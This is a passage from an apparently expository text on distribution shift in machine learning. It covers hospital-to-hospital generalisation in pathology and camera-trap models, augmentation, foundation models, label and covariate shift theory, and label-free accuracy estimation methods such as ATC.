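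A model can also fail at a new hospital with similar patients if the hospital observes them differently. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) makes this point about models that use the timing and frequency of measurements. Nurses may check a patient's blood pressure every hour because they are worried, or because the ward checks everyone every hour. A model that learned to treat frequent checks as a warning sign in the first kind of ward would raise many false alarms in the second. The paper recommends testing across measurement practices as well as across patients, which in practice means holding out hospitals known to monitor patients differently.

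## Preparing a model before the new site is known

A developer who finds a large drop in performance at a held-out hospital can often reduce it before the new hospital sends any slides. Using only source data, the developer can alter the training images, add more hospitals, change the training objective or start from a foundation model. On tissue slides and camera-trap images, foundation models have brought some of the largest gains, while the gains from special training objectives have been the least dependable.

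### Imitating differences in staining

Pathology laboratories colour most tissue with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. Laboratories apply them in different strengths, and software can imitate this with an augmentation called stain colour jitter:

1. Convert each pixel to optical density, −log(I/I₀), where I is the light that came through the tissue and I₀ the light that went in. The densities of the two dyes add up.
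2. Split the density into a haematoxylin part h and an eosin part e.
3. Replace h with αh + β, where α is a random number near 1 and β one near 0, and do the same for e with fresh random numbers.
4. Add the parts together and convert back to colours.

Changing the stain in an image doesn't change the shapes of the nuclei, so the label stays the same. The model trains on the same tumour in many stains over many rounds, so relying on one particular shade no longer lowers its error.

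Ordinary image augmentation achieves part of this. Sagawa and colleagues applied a standard mixture of random alterations to the training images, including colour changes, and blanked out random squares. Accuracy at the Camelyon17 test hospital rose from 70.8% to 82.0% without any data from that hospital. Accuracy at the source hospitals also rose, from 85.8% to 90.6%, so some of the gain is probably a general improvement. Results still varied between random seeds as much as before, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

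The same recipe helped little on other data. Macro F1 at new camera traps went from 30.6 to 32.2, and accuracy in the worst region on a satellite land-use task went from 33.7% to 34.8%. Estimates of wealth from satellite images with seven colour channels did not improve. This pattern makes sense because colour changes resemble the difference between two hospitals, but no standard alteration turns one camera's background into another's. Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation for counting wheat heads, because cropping a photograph can cut off labelled heads. They also used none for text or molecules, where suitable alterations are less developed. Consistency training, discussed later, also depends on augmentation.

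### Varying only what should not matter

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, designed alterations for particular kinds of site. They ask whether each feature of an image differs between sites and whether it helps to predict the label at new ones. In camera-trap pictures, the exact arrangement of trees and the habitat both differ between sites, but only the habitat helps to predict the label. It indicates which species are likely to be present, since African elephants, for example, do not live in Guatemalan forest. Many animals are also so blurred or hidden that the habitat is a large part of the evidence. A targeted augmentation therefore randomises the trees and keeps the habitat.

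Gao and colleagues cut the animal out of its picture and paste it onto a background from another training camera that has recorded the same species. Macro F1 at new cameras rose from 30.2 without augmentation to 36.5, while the best competing method reached 33.3. Pasting animals onto any background gave 34.7, so most of the gain came from changing the background and a smaller part from choosing a plausible one. Choosing a plausible background mattered more for recognising birds from recordings. Pasting calls onto recordings from any region raised macro F1 from 27.8 to 33.7, and using only recordings from the same region raised it to 37.8.

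For Camelyon17, their targeted augmentation is stain colour jitter, which reached 90.5% at the test hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method. That 15-point lead probably overstates the benefit. One of the competing methods was the same standard mixture of alterations that Sagawa and colleagues used to get 82.0%, so a lead of 8 or 9 points seems a fairer estimate.

The developer has to know in advance what differs between sites. Stain jitter works on Camelyon17 because pathologists already knew that staining varies, but it would do little about a scanner that blurs fine detail. A wrong guess can also do harm. Strong colour changes to photographs of skin, for example, could destroy colour information that helps the model identify a lesion.

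### Why more sites help more than more data

Suppose a developer has three source hospitals, and tumours are common at one and rare at the other two. There are also a hundred irrelevant characteristics, such as a greenish tint or a particular file compression, which each hospital has or lacks as if by a coin toss. Each characteristic has a 2/2³, or one in four, chance of matching the pattern of tumour frequencies, directly or in reverse, so about 25 of the hundred will look informative. With ten hospitals, the chance falls to 2/2¹⁰, and on average only 0.2 of the hundred will look informative. Adding ten times as many patients from the original three hospitals would not remove any of the 25 false cues.

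Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with unlimited data from each of D sites, drawn at random from the same population as the new ones. Let p be the number of site-dependent features, and let C be the extra error, compared with the best possible model, of ignoring all of them, including the useful ones. Without augmentation, and with fewer sites than features, the expected extra error at new sites is at least

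C × (1 − D/p)

Their simulation has 505 such features, of which only 5 are useful. With 10 sites the bound is 98% of C, so the model does hardly better than one that ignores the site-dependent features. With 100 sites it is still 80%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of examples per site. Targeted augmentation removes the 500 useless features. Once there are enough sites for the 5 that remain, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

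Results on real data are at least in the same direction. For camera traps, Sagawa and colleagues had true labels for pictures from 3,215 cameras beyond the 243 in the usual training set. Adding these pictures to the training set raised macro F1 from 47.0 to 54.6 at familiar cameras and from 32.2 to 44.0 at new ones. The gain was larger at new cameras, where the number of training sites should matter most. However, the model also had several times as many pictures, and the comparison can't separate the effect of more sites from the effect of more pictures.

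The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained versions of its household robot model π0.5 (2025) on recordings from between 3 and 104 homes, then tested them in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Performance generally rose with the number of homes, and the version trained on 104 homes did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Recordings from other kinds of robot also mattered, and the model did markedly worse without them.

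### When an added site brings a false cue

Adding training data from a second hospital can make a model less accurate for some patients. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia. It compared models trained on one hospital's collection with models trained on that collection plus a second, and tested each model on patients from both hospitals. It measured accuracy in the worst of four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy in the worst group, even though the test included that hospital's own patients.

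The problem arises because prevalence differs between collections, with pneumonia appearing in 6.8% of the images in one and 1.3% in another. A model trained on the pooled data can therefore use the hospital as a shortcut to the label, as it can with tissue slides, and will then miss more cases at hospitals where pneumonia is rare. The source is also easy to recognise, since a network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from a square of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 bad cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom the hospital cue would label correctly and fell for the rest, which is good evidence that the models were using the cue.

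An obvious remedy is to discard healthy patients from one collection until the disease is equally common in both. This improved the pooled model in 45 of the 47 cases, but the improved model beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had originally helped.

These results are weaker evidence about new sites than they may seem, because Compton and colleagues never tested on a third hospital. They also used a severe measure, accuracy in the worst group, which had a median of 16% for pneumonia. They cite an earlier study by Zech and colleagues in which pooling data from two hospitals raised average accuracy and AUROC. Compton and colleagues generally saw the most harm when the added hospital had much less of the disease, so a developer should compare disease frequencies before pooling and be most careful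 in that case.

### Special training objectives

Developers can also change the training objective to discourage dependence on the site. Invariance penalties add a cost when the model behaves differently at different source sites. One of them, variance risk extrapolation, minimises

average of R_s + λ × variance of R_s

where R_s is the error at source site s and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Invariant risk minimisation looks instead for internal features from which one and the same classifier is best at every source site.

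*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods with standard training on DomainBed, a test bed of seven image datasets, giving every method the same data and tuning effort. No method beat well-tuned standard training by more than one percentage point on average. One likely reason is that a large network can fit all the source sites almost perfectly, whatever cues it uses. Its errors are then near zero at every source site, so the penalty has almost no differences between sites to reduce.

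The goal may also be out of reach. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that if hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, no choice of features can make the hospital irrelevant to the label. They model the differences instead:

log-odds of tumour at site s = g(x) + γ_s

Here g is a network that all sites share, and γ_s is the offset for site s, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance is estimated from the source sites. A new hospital's offset is unknown, so the prediction averages over its possible values. With two classes, averaging doesn't change which class is more probable, but it moves the predicted probability closer to 50%. If g(x) is 2 and the offsets have a standard deviation of 1, the probability falls from 88% to 84%.

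On held-out Camelyon17 hospitals, their offset model had higher accuracy and better probabilities than standard training and the invariance penalties, though the test used only a small network. They also tested it on four tasks of predicting the activity of molecules, treating groups of similar molecules as sites. On one task, standard training reached 79.0% accuracy, while all three penalties reached only 72% to 73%. On two others, all three penalties did better than standard training, but results varied so much between runs that the differences mean little. The offset model had the highest accuracy on all four tasks. But on two of them its accuracy hardly changed between runs, which would also happen if it predicted that every molecule was inactive.

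*Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its method suppresses the network channels that carry information about the hospital. It reached 84.3% to 86.6% on Camelyon17, while older objectives applied to a standard model reached 71.6% to 76.1%. The results table does not include standard training alone. The method also mixes visual styles between training examples, and this augmentation may explain most of its advantage. Simple augmentation had already reached 82.0%, and stain jitter 90.5%.

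### Starting from a foundation model

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a general model pre-trained on captioned images from the internet, on the same source sites. The networks compared below differ greatly in size, so the results reflect each approach as a whole.

| Preparation | Camelyon17, accuracy at test hospital (%) | Camera traps, macro F1 at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 70.8 | 30.6 |
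| Standard augmentation (Sagawa and colleagues) | 82.0 | 32.2 |
| Targeted augmentation (Gao and colleagues) | 90.5 | 36.5 |
| Labels from 3,215 more cameras (Sagawa and colleagues) | – | 44.0 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned (Gao and colleagues) | 96.0 | 43.5 |
| CLIP with targeted augmentation (Gao and colleagues) | 97.1 | 45.5 |

Targeted augmentation still helps CLIP, but only by one or two points. CLIP also still does worse at new camera traps, where its macro F1 is 12 points below the 55.6 it reaches at familiar ones.

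*PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) tested eight foundation models on pathology patches from the five Camelyon17 hospitals. For each of the twenty ordered pairs of hospitals, it trained a logistic regression on the unchanged model's features, using 14,000 labelled patches from the first hospital, and tested it at the second. Mean AUROC at the second hospital ranged from 0.885 for CLIP to 0.996 for Virchow2, which was pre-trained on 3.1 million slides. With the best models, labels from one hospital were therefore enough to rank patches almost perfectly at the other four.

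Koyun measured calibration by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated probability and averages the gaps between stated and observed frequency, weighted by group size. This error varied about twice as much with the target hospital as with the source hospital, whereas AUROC varied little with either. Differences in staining could explain the contrast. Logistic regression gives each patch a score w·z + b, where z holds the patch's features. If a hospital's stain adds roughly the same vector d to every patch's features, all the scores there move by about w·d, which changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

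More source labels usually lowered the calibration error at the target. Going from 140 patches to 14,000 lowered it in 150 of 160 combinations of model and hospital pair. But when the meaning of the label changed as well, as when Koyun trained on lymph-node tumours and tested on types of bowel polyp, AUROC was close to chance and more source labels raised the calibration error in 28 of 32 combinations.

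PRISM is a poor guide to which model will be best calibrated. On three other datasets, changing one setting of the logistic regression barely changed how the models ranked by AUROC but greatly changed how they ranked by calibration. The hospital test also kept the classes balanced, so it did not measure the effect of label shift.

The choice of classifier on top of the foundation model can matter as much as the model. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual single classifier with an average over 1,000 plausible ones, all working on features from the pathology model Phikon. They report up to 88% less calibration error than the alternatives they tried, with the largest gains at hospitals absent from training. The 88% figure comes from the most favourable comparison, so a typical gain would be smaller.

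### Hospital signatures in foundation models

These models can transfer well between hospitals and still encode which hospital an image came from. In the ten models that de Jong and colleagues tested, the features predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) puts the accuracy for the centre at 93% to 99% in all but one model. It also summarises a later study by Kömen and colleagues, in which twenty models had robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the features for each centre still left some loss of performance between centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead retrains ten such models so that their features carry less information about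 the centre.

These findings are compatible with Koyun's AUROCs, because the hospital signature hardly varies within one hospital's training data. The signature becomes dangerous when a developer pools data from hospitals with different disease frequencies, because the classifier can then use the foundation model's features to identify the hospital very accurately and predict disease from that.

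## What unlabelled data from a site can and cannot reveal

The fourth hospital now has a prepared model and a growing collection of its own unlabelled slides. It can measure how often each kind of image occurs and how often the model flags a patch. To estimate the model's accuracy from those frequencies, it has to assume something about how it differs from the source hospitals, and different assumptions can give very different estimates.

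### Different accuracies from the same slides

Suppose the model answers only yes or no for each patch. On fresh data from the source hospitals, where half the patches contain tumour, it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so its accuracy is 80%. It flags 60% of patches there and 36% at the fourth hospital.

Under label shift, tumour and normal tissue each look the same as before, so the model still flags 90% of tumour patches and 30% of normal ones. If π is the prevalence at the fourth hospital, then

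0.36 = 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π)

which gives a prevalence of 10%. Of every 1,000 patches, 100 contain tumour. The model flags 90 of those and 270 of the 900 normal ones, so its accuracy is 72% and only a quarter of the flagged patches contain tumour.

If we instead assume covariate shift, with the model's answer as the input, the chance of tumour given that answer is the same as at the source hospitals, 75% for flagged patches and 12.5% for the rest. Prevalence at the fourth hospital would then be 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 35%, and accuracy would be 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

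| | Source hospitals | Fourth hospital, label shift | Fourth hospital, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches flagged | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% | 83% |
| Flagged patches with tumour | 75% | 25% | 75% |

The hospital can't even tell whether the model has become more or less accurate. More slides would make the 36% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which assumption is right, because both fit that figure exactly. If concept shift is unrestricted, any accuracy is possible. The fourth hospital might count exactly the flagged patches as tumour (100% accuracy), exactly the unflagged ones (0%), or some mix that puts accuracy in between.

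### Why no estimator is right under every shift

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider a deployer who knows the source distribution P(x, y) and the target input distribution P(x) exactly. They prove that, without further assumptions, the deployer can determine an arbitrary model's target accuracy if and only if this knowledge also determines P(y | x) at the target.

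If what the deployer knows determines P(y | x), the deployer can calculate the model's chance of being right on each target input and average these to get its accuracy. If it doesn't, at least two versions of P(y | x), A and B, fit everything the deployer knows. Suppose a model answers "normal" wherever tumour is more probable under A than under B, and "tumour" wherever it is less probable. The model is more likely to be wrong under A on all those inputs, so its total error is higher under A. The deployer can't tell which error is the true one, because the data are the same in both cases.

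Anyone who knew P(y | x) at the target could also build the best possible classifier there by choosing the more probable label for each input. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier. It follows that no single estimator is right under every kind of shift. A method that correctly estimates 72% accuracy under label shift will also give 72% under covariate shift, where the right answer is 83%. Every label-free estimate depends on some assumption about the shift, stated or not. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for guarantees that must hold in each class.

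Label shift and covariate shift can imply the same error for a particular model. Garg and colleagues conclude from an example with two overlapping bell curves, one per class, that the errors differ for every model. This is slightly too strong, because their derivation contains a sign error. The two errors are equal when the classes are equally common at the source and the threshold is halfway between the curves. The corollary doesn't depend on this, because it needs only one model for which the errors differ. Even when the two assumptions imply the same accuracy, they can disagree about the share of flagged patches that contain tumour, which matters more. A yes-or-no model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on balanced source data has 80% accuracy under both assumptions. But if it flags 26% of patches at a new site, 31% of the flagged patches contain tumour under label shift and 80%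 under covariate shift.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. In the worked example, label shift alone would keep the flagged share between 30% (no tumours) and 90% (all tumours). If the model flagged only 20% of patches at the fourth hospital, and sampling error couldn't explain it, something besides prevalence must have changed. The model's full scores allow a stricter check, because under label shift their histogram must be a mixture of the source histograms for tumour and normal patches. Passing this check doesn't confirm label shift, since other shifts can produce the same mixture. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because, as long as the target inputs also occur at the source, any change in their frequencies is compatible with an unchanged P(y | x).

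### Recovering class frequencies from a confusion matrix

The label-shift calculation extends to any number of classes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call the general method black box shift estimation, because it needs only the model's predictions. Write S for source, T for target and ŷ for the model's prediction. Then for each class i,

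P_T(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ P_S(ŷ = i | y = j) × P_T(y = j)

The deployer solves these equations as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled source data kept out of training, and record how often it predicts each class for each true class. These rates form the confusion matrix.
2. Run it on the unlabelled target data, and record the share of predictions in each class.
3. Solve for the unknown class frequencies at the target.
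4. Multiply each class's frequency by the model's sensitivity for that class at the source, and add up the results to get the accuracy.

Prevalence may change by different amounts in different groups of people. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) therefore applies the same arithmetic to each group separately and then weights the groups by their size at the target.

Lipton and colleagues need three assumptions: the shift is a label shift, every class at the target also occurs at the source, and the confusion matrix is invertible, so that the equations have only one solution. The model itself can be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated. With two classes the solution is

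π = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a model flags tumour and normal patches equally often, the denominator is zero and its predictions cannot be used to estimate prevalence. If a camera-trap model could not tell two species of fox apart, the equations would give their combined frequency but not the frequency of each. The underlying requirement, stated in *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), is that the classes' input distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others.

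A weak model can meet this condition and still give poor estimates. In the worked example the denominator is 0.6, so an error in the flagged share produces an error 1.7 times as large in the prevalence estimate. With 1,000 independent patches, the flagged share has a standard error of 1.5 points and the prevalence estimate has one of 2.5 points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, the error in the prevalence estimate would be ten times the error in the flagged share. In Lipton and colleagues' error bound, one term shrinks with more labelled source examples and another with more unlabelled target examples, so adding target slides doesn't reduce the error that comes from a small source test. If the true specificity in the worked example were 68% instead of the measured 70%, the prevalence would be 6.9%, not 10%.

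The deployer can reduce some of this error by using the model's probabilities, not just its final answers. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a "soft" confusion matrix built from these probabilities, which may be invertible when the "hard" matrix built from final answers is not. It also describes a maximum-likelihood alternative, which finds the class frequencies that make the target inputs most likely, using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones.

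Epidemiologists had described a forerunner of the confusion-matrix method by 1966. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom had the disease. One January, it suddenly predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. If the label-shift assumption holds, there is an outbreak, and the method estimates its size.

But a change in the images can look like a change in prevalence. If the fourth hospital's scanner raised the model's false-positive rate from 30% to 36%, the model would flag 36% of patches even if none contained tumour, and the method would still report a prevalence of 10%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) found the same weakness in every estimator of class frequency it tested. Many coped well with label shift, but all became markedly worse when the appearance of the classes changed too, and all had trouble with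 concept shift.

### Importance weighting and overlapping inputs

Under covariate shift, the deployer can estimate accuracy by importance weighting. Each labelled source example gets the weight

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

so that inputs that are twice as common at the target count double. The weighted share of correct predictions on source data then estimates accuracy at the target. The label-shift estimate has the same form, with P_T(y) / P_S(y) as the weight. In the worked example, the two assumptions amount to different weights on the same 100 source patches:

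| Source patches | Number | Weight under label shift | Weight under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, flagged | 45 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Normal, flagged | 15 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Tumour, not flagged | 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Normal, not flagged | 35 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The model correctly classifies the 45 flagged tumour patches and the 35 unflagged normal ones. Their weights add up to 9 + 63 = 72 under label shift and 27 + 56 = 83 under covariate shift.

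Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, use the general weight P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y), which is correct for any shift if every combination of input and label at the target also occurs at the source. Estimating this weight requires some information about labels at the target, so they use two small batches of target data with different, known shares of positive cases.

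Importance weighting also requires every kind of input at the target to occur at the source, because it works by reweighting source examples. Suppose 30% of the fourth hospital's slides are darker than any source slide, and the model's accuracy on the other 70%, estimated by weighting, is 90%. Correctly classified patches from the lighter slides then make up 63% of all patches. The model could get anywhere from none to all of the dark patches right, so its overall accuracy is between 63% and 93%. Only labels, or an assumption that the model does as well on dark slides as on lighter ones, can narrow that range.

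Even when the inputs overlap, the weights can be too uneven to use. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show that the weighted estimate is right on average but can vary enormously from sample to sample. In one example, the source and target data come from bell curves with the same centre, but the standard deviation is 1 for the source and 10 for the target. The source sample contains very few points far from the centre, and these get such large weights that they outweigh all the others. In a classification experiment where the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, a classifier trained with the correct weights still had an error near 50% after 5,000 examples. The error fell quickly when the ratio was 0.75, as theory predicts, because the weights have finite variance only when the ratio is above about 0.71.

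Weighting source data is hard with hospital images. When a network can tell the source and target hospitals apart almost perfectly, as Howard and colleagues' networks could, the features it uses hardly overlap between the hospitals, and weights based on those features are close to zero for most source slides. A deployer can instead compute weights from a few coarse features, such as average stain darkness. The assumption must then hold for those features, so patches with the same darkness must be equally likely to contain tumour at both hospitals. This is much less plausible than the same assumption about the full image.

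### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limit how large the target error can be, without assuming a particular kind of shift. Let H be the class of models that the developer could choose from, such as all networks of a certain design. For yes-or-no classification and every model h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

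Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates at the source and the target, and d is a divergence between the two distributions of inputs. Two models in H may disagree at different rates at the source and the target, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error, which is the smallest ε_S + ε_T that any one model in H can reach.

Call the model that reaches it h*. The proof has three steps:

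1. Wherever h is wrong at the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree at the target.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement at the source by at most ½d.
3. Wherever they disagree at the source, one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

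Estimating the divergence requires no labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues estimate a closely related quantity by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it misclassifies a fraction *a* of the source inputs and a fraction *b* of the target inputs, the estimate is 2(1 − *a* − *b*). Random guessing gives 0. An error rate of 10% on each gives 1.6, and the bound includes half of this, which adds 80 percentage points.

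For large networks and hospital images, the bound is therefore usually too loose to be a useful forecast. If a network in H can identify the hospital almost perfectly, ½d is close to 1 and the bound permits any error. The model may still work well. The pathology foundation models described earlier encode the hospital very clearly, yet classifiers built on the best of them ranked patches at other hospitals almost perfectly.

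A small divergence does not guarantee low error at the target either, because λ includes the error of h* at the target, which nobody can measure without target labels. Suppose the fourth hospital has exactly the same images as the source hospitals but counts a patch as tumour only when tumour fills half the central square. If 12% of patches contain some tumour but less than that, any model must be wrong about each of them at one hospital or the other. So λ is at least 12%, although d is zero and no comparison of images would show a difference. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the divergence may not help when no model can do well on both source and target data. This limits adaptation methods that make source and target features look alike.

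### What the impossibility theorems add

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, an algorithm can't escape the bound by using the unlabelled target data. Covariate shift with a small divergence does not guarantee success, and neither does covariate shift with a small λ. In either case, for any algorithm and any amount of data, there is a problem on which the algorithm has at least an even chance of an error of 50% or more.

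One of their constructions places inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. The source data occupy the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target data occupy the even-numbered points. When the spacing is narrow, a threshold classifier can barely tell the two sets apart, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both sets and so none can have a different label in each. Yet the target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Whatever classifier the algorithm outputs, its error rates in those two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

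This is compatible with Garg and colleagues' conclusion that covariate shift with overlapping inputs is enough to determine accuracy, because they assume perfect knowledge of the distributions. Such knowledge would require seeing every possible input many times. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that in realistic problems the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. No two hospitals will produce identical patches, so assuming covariate shift is of little use unless similar-looking patches also tend to have the same label. That is usually a reasonable assumption for tissue, but it can fail when a new stain makes normal tissue look like tumour.

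The paper also shows that importance weighting can do serious harm. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are all 1 except in a narrow band near the top, where they are 0. All the target inputs lie in an even narrower strip above that band. The developer must choose a cut-off below which the model predicts 1 and above which it predicts 0. Standard training puts the cut-off at the bottom of the band, because misclassifying the strip produces fewer errors than misclassifying the band. Weighting the source data to resemble the target moves the cut-off to the very top. If the target labels are 1, like the source labels in the strip, weighting cuts the target error from 100% to 0%. If they are 0, weighting raises it from 0% to 100%. The developer has the same data in both cases, so cannot tell from them whether weighting will help or harm.

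In this simple version, labels of 0 at the target violate covariate shift, so someone who knew that covariate shift held would know to use the weights. In the theorem, source and target points alternate within the strip, so both sets of target labels are consistent with covariate shift, and knowing that it holds no longer settles whether to use the weights.

### Grounds for choosing an assumption

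An assumption has to be justified by knowledge of how the data arise. Lipton and colleagues consider label shift plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the same justification and extend estimation under label shift to continuous outcomes. Covariate shift is a more natural assumption when the input causes the label. At the fourth hospital, label shift would be a reasonable starting point if the hospital used the same scanner, stain and labelling rules as a source hospital but saw more low-risk patients. The causal direction isn't always clear. Tumours change how tissue looks, but the recorded labels come from pathologists who drew outlines after looking at the image.

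A deployer who can't choose between the assumptions could calculate the accuracy under each and report the range, 72% to 83%. This range is better than either figure alone, but the true accuracy could fall outside it if several things changed at once.

Some newer methods allow the inputs and their relationship to the labels to change together, within a restricted family of shifts. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) tests a method that picks the shift whose implied inputs best match those at the target site. Even within such a family, different shifts can produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so no amount of unlabelled data can tell them apart. Other shifts produce inputs too similar to distinguish with the available samples. Choi used the estimated shift to build prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of answers meant to contain the truth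 at a chosen rate. In a simulation that matched the method's assumptions and had informative inputs, also adjusting the model's predictions for the shift shortened the ranges by about 30%, and they still contained the truth at close to the intended rate. In other simulations the sets missed the truth much too often, and on real data the adjustment brought no consistent benefit. Deciding when to make that adjustment from source labels and target inputs alone remains an open problem.

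## Estimating accuracy at a site without labels

Label-free methods estimate a model's accuracy at a new site from its behaviour on unlabelled data there. Each method assumes that some link between that behaviour and the model's errors still holds at the new site. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these methods also commonly assume that P(y | x) is unchanged. No method can be accurate under every shift, so deployers need to know how each one fails.

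### Average confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. If a model is calibrated, its average confidence over a set of patches equals its accuracy on them. The fourth hospital could therefore estimate the model's accuracy by running it on the hospital's slides and averaging the confidences. This assumes the model is calibrated there, which is doubtful. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and calibrating them on source data doesn't make them calibrated elsewhere. On FMoW, the satellite land-use dataset in WILDS, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 33.5 percentage points before calibration on source data and by 12.8 after it.

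A variant called difference of confidences estimates target accuracy by subtracting the drop in average confidence from the source accuracy. Suppose the model has 90% accuracy and 94% average confidence on source data, and 88% average confidence at the fourth hospital. Using average confidence alone gives an estimate of 88% accuracy. The variant subtracts the six-point drop from 90% and estimates 84%. It allows for overconfidence but assumes the model is equally overconfident at both sites. On FMoW, after calibration, it was off by 4.5 points.

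Confidence can also stay high when the model has never seen anything like the input. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) explains that a network's output probabilities reflect uncertainty from overlapping classes but poorly reflect how unfamiliar an input is. For example, a tumour classifier gives low confidence to a patch that looks halfway between tumour and normal, but it may give 99% to a patch in an unknown stain if that patch lands far on the tumour side of the decision boundary.

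### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, counts low-confidence cases instead of averaging. For example:

1. Run the model on 1,000 labelled source cases kept out of training. It gets 900 right, an accuracy of 90%.
2. Set a confidence threshold so that 100 cases fall below it, as many as there were errors.
3. Run the model on 5,000 unlabelled target cases and count how many fall below the same threshold. Suppose 900 do.
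4. Take their share, 18%, as the estimated error rate. The predicted accuracy is 82%.

The 100 source cases below the threshold don't have to be the 100 errors. Perhaps only 50 of them are errors, and the other 50 errors have confidences above the threshold. The estimate is still right, because the 50 confident errors cancel out the 50 correct answers given with low confidence. In general,

true accuracy = share above the threshold − confident errors + low-confidence correct answers

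where all the terms are shares of the total. ATC is exact when the last two terms are equal. Step 2 makes them equal on source data, and the method assumes that they stay equal at the target.

Suppose the model gets 450 of the 900 low-confidence cases at the fourth hospital right. ATC's estimate of 82% is then correct if 450 of the 4,100 confident answers are wrong. But if the hospital's stain makes another 600 normal patches look like obvious tumour, 1,050 of the confident answers are wrong. The model then gets 3,050 + 450 = 3,500 of the 5,000 cases right, an accuracy of 70%. ATC still predicts 82% because the confidences are the same in both scenarios.

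In Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC's estimates were usually the closest to the true accuracy. They were off by about 2.7 percentage points on FMoW and 1.6 on product reviews by new authors. When the classes stayed the same but included kinds of object absent from training, ATC's average error rose to between about 7 and 18 points across four datasets, though the other methods did even worse. A hospital that treats a tumour type the source hospitals rarely saw would face a similar shift.

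They also prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a toy problem like Zhao's, with one core feature and one spurious feature. The proof requires the core feature to keep the same range of values within each class. If that range shrinks at the target because the clearest examples are missing, ATC can overestimate accuracy, since too few low-confidence correct answers remain to offset the confident errors.

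### Agreement between separately trained models

A developer can also estimate the error rate without using predicted probabilities, by training the same network twice on the source data with different random seeds and running both versions on the target data. The estimate is the share of inputs on which the two versions disagree.

This works if the networks are calibrated as a group. Imagine training many of them, and suppose that whenever a fraction q of them calls a patch tumour, the chance that it contains tumour is also q. A network picked at random is then wrong if it answers "tumour" and the patch is normal, or the reverse, which has probability

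q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

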